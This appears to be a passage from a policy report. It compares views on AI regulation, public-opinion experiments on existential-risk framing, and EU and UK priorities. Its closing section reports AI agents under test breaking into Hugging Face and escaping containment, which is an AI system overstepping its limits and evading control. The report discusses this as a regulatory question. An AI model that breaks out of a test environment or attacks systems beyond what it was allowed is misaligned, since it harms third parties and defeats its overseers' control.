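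Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer by proposing conditional rules. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when models reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. Safety cases for weak models would also be easy to write. This is a good defence of testing and reporting, which impose little burden if the fears turn out to be wrong, but a weaker defence of licences or a halt to development. For those measures, officials would have to decide when a model had reached the threshold using tests that Bengio and colleagues themselves consider unreliable.

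### Putting documented harms first

The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models. The researchers who wrote it objected within days, in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They wrote that the letter ignored harms that were already happening, namely companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people.

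Their second premise was that these harms come from decisions by people and companies, which the law can change. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides this by exaggerating what the products can do and making the machine seem responsible instead of its builder. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, and to be accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people affected, such as workers traumatised by filtering AI output, to have a say in the rules.

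Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said the letter's priorities served the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Several people who hold this view wanted the law to cover the development of AI models, not only their uses. Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote the paper, helped to lead the AI Now Institute's April 2023 brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. The brief points out that models can produce hate speech and repeat phone numbers or medical documents from their training data, whatever product a customer builds. It argues that only the original developer can fix this, so the law should cover the development stage. The signatories, more than 50 according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI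 Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, also opposed letting developers escape their duties with a disclaimer, as the Council's text would have allowed.

Anderljung and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about when to regulate, but only for the few most capable models. The AI Now brief called for a definition broad enough to include fairly mundane statistical models that predict patients' health from hospital data. It also warned against writing narrow benchmarks into law, since a facial recognition system can score well on average but much worse for racial minorities.

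Putting documented harms first is a bad rule for irreversible harms, because a harm has to happen before anyone can document it. The AI Now brief offers a partial reply, because duties at the development stage would reduce some risks before anyone had thought of the harmful use. That works for privacy and bias, but a hospital could not tell from a model's disclosed training data whether the model could break into its network.

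The claim that talk of AGI helps large companies is partly right. Such talk makes their products sound more powerful, and they can afford a licensing process that smaller companies can't. *Frontier AI Regulation* had six lead authors, three of whom worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. However, OpenAI was also lobbying to weaken the EU's rules in this period, and a claim can be true even if a company benefits from it. The companies' interest is a good reason to want independent evidence about dangerous capabilities, which supporters of early regulation also want.

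### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. Their argument begins with the difference between inventing a method and putting it to use. A study they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

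Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from its use, so they argue that slow adoption gives people time to adapt. They think it also helps people stay in control, because an organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until the system has done well on less important ones. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle the matter, just as further measurements settled whether an asteroid would hit the Earth.

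They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. They argue that too many people already know how to build capable models for such policies to work, and that the cost keeps falling. The policies would also make more products depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, as with the fifty hiring tools built on one biased model. They favour resilience, meaning preparing society to limit the damage from attacks or accidents and to recover afterwards. Against biological weapons, for example, governments could control dangerous materials more tightly, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

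They also doubt both halves of the EU's approach. A high-risk category such as hiring may include both software that rejects applicants and software that merely reads scanned forms. Duties on model developers may require them to manage risks in settings they cannot foresee. But according to a legal review in Jotwell, their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

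The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of jobs but not of safety. He argued that AI is abnormal because it can acquire dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that this could justify extraordinary regulation to keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. They agreed that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI, but said that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders have gained a lot from these programs because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

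Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that restrictions would help for only a few months, until open models caught up. Tests by the AI Security Institute, which estimated the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months, support this. But a few months could matter a great deal to a hospital with many security flaws to repair. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time if done well.

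Advocates of resilience concede that governments have not done enough to build it. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Resilience needs action from thousands of organisations, whereas the EU's strictest rules for models apply to about ten companies. Resilience is therefore a sensible goal but risky to rely on alone, at least until organisations such as hospitals have the money and staff to do their part.

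### Duties that serve both concerns

Some researchers reject the choice between present and future harms. Bengio and colleagues write that this "is not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and solutions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and argues for addressing short-term and long-term risks together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms can make other catastrophes worse. If AI-generated falsehoods destroyed trust in health authorities, for example, a future pandemic would be harder to contain.

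The main texts for the other three positions do agree on quite a lot.

| Measure | Early action on capability | Documented harms first | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about models and their training data | Yes, for regulators | Yes, disclosed by law | Yes, for high-stakes systems |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Not discussed | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not discussed | Yes |
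| Duties on the original developer | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, for all general-purpose models | Some, but not for risks that depend on how customers use a model |
| Licences for powerful models | Possibly | Not proposed | No |

The first three measures could help both the nurse and the hospital's security team. If a developer has to record how it built and tested a model, a regulator can ask about bias or cyberattacks. The EU Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents cover both the theft of a model's weights and a breach of fundamental rights.

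However, not every measure works this way. Publishing a model's weights gives small companies and independent researchers more power, but it also gives criminals a copy that nobody can recall. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is unlikely to work here, because a measure that reduces one danger can increase the other. Shared duties also do not settle how officials spend their time, since the name-swapping test on CVs and the simulated cyberattack need different expertise.

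### Whether one concern displaces the other

People who put AI's documented harms first often say that warnings about extinction distract from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within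 ten years, or how much they would matter.

People who read the warnings rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The warnings had a less consistent effect on their view of immediate harms.

| Change in rating of immediate harms after reading about existential risk | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
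| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first of these changes was clearly significant after statistical adjustment, and it is evidence against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the claim, narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (its adjusted *p*-value was 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

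This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage, and none of the experiments' participants were recruited in the EU. Other research also suggests that nearby harms matter more to the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the messages are about topics such as jobs and mental health.

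The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That overstates the result, because a regulator's time and money are limited in a way that public concern is not. A person can rate both risks nine out of ten, but an official who spends a week on a cyber evaluation cannot spend the same week on a biased hiring tool. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to agendas, funding and expertise inside institutions.

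There is some evidence that attention to future capabilities has displaced work on present harms within institutions. The AI Security Institute stopped working on bias, and the EU Code's drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory list of risks while keeping weapons and loss of control. But it is hard to show that fear of future AI caused these changes. The minister who narrowed the institute's remit gave a different reason, and neither the Commission nor its critics blamed concern about AGI for the later delay to the duties on hiring tools.

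### What the EU and UK have put first

The two governments' priorities look different depending on what one measures.

| | Risks named | Binding force | Staff and money | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, deployed harms | Discrimination, privacy breaches, illegal content, abusive images | Binding | Spread across the Commission and national authorities | Data protection and platform laws already apply; hiring duties from December 2027 |
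| EU, general-capability risks | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation | Duties binding, Code voluntary | 38 staff in the AI Office's safety team | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| UK, deployed harms | Discrimination, privacy breaches, illegal content, fraud | Mostly binding, through older laws | Existing regulators, with £10 million offered in 2024 for AI expertise | Already apply, with gaps for chatbots |
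| UK, general-capability risks | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Voluntary testing | More than 100 technical staff, and roughly $80 million a year | Testing since 2023; no law requiring access |

The British government has spent far more on testing advanced models than it offered existing regulators in 2024, which fits the Lords committee's complaint about its priorities. Taken alone, the spending would suggest that ministers cared most about future capabilities. But only the regulators have legal powers, which points to a greater concern with present harms.

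The EU has binding rules for both present harms and the risks of future capabilities, so the timing of those rules is a better guide to its priorities. The duties on advanced models came first, and the Digital Omnibus widened the gap between the two sets of rules. Even so, the EU has not necessarily put most of its effort into extreme risks. The AI Office's safety team is small, most of the office's first requests for information concerned copyright and training data, and the Omnibus also banned nudification systems.

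Staff numbers are the weakest part of the comparison. Data protection authorities, equality bodies and Ofcom all work on present harms, but much of that work has nothing to do with AI, so counting all their staff would overstate the effort. Counting only specialist AI teams would understate it, because the investigators who handled ChatGPT and Grok would be left out. The figures can show that Britain has invested more than the EU in testing models, but not how either divides its total effort between present and future harms.

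### Incidents that fit neither category

The incidents of 2026 do not fit neatly on either side of this dispute. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they caused real harm to a known victim. Unlike ordinary harms from deployed AI, however, this one came from a test, and one of the two models was not on the market. It also involved cyberattack and loss of control, which are usually discussed as future risks.

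The attack is hardest to reconcile with the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to come mainly from deployment, and expected systems to be shown reliable on less important tasks before anyone trusted them with more important ones. In this case, the test itself caused the damage. They could reasonably answer that isolating the test systems better would have prevented the damage, and that this is normal security engineering. The UK institute's trouble with containment suggests that such engineering is harder than this answer implies.

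People who want early action on capability can point out that a rule applying only at sale would have come too late. But Hugging Face survived, and a break-in during a badly contained test is weak evidence that AI will permanently escape human control. The incident also supports what "Stochastic Parrots" says about responsibility, since people at OpenAI designed and ran the test.

Who should deal with such an incident therefore depends less on the old division between present and future harms than on whether the developer could have prevented it and whether a regulator had any power over the test. Neither the AI Act, as the Commission reads it, nor Britain's proposed clause on agents would let a regulator step in before an agent had escaped from a test.
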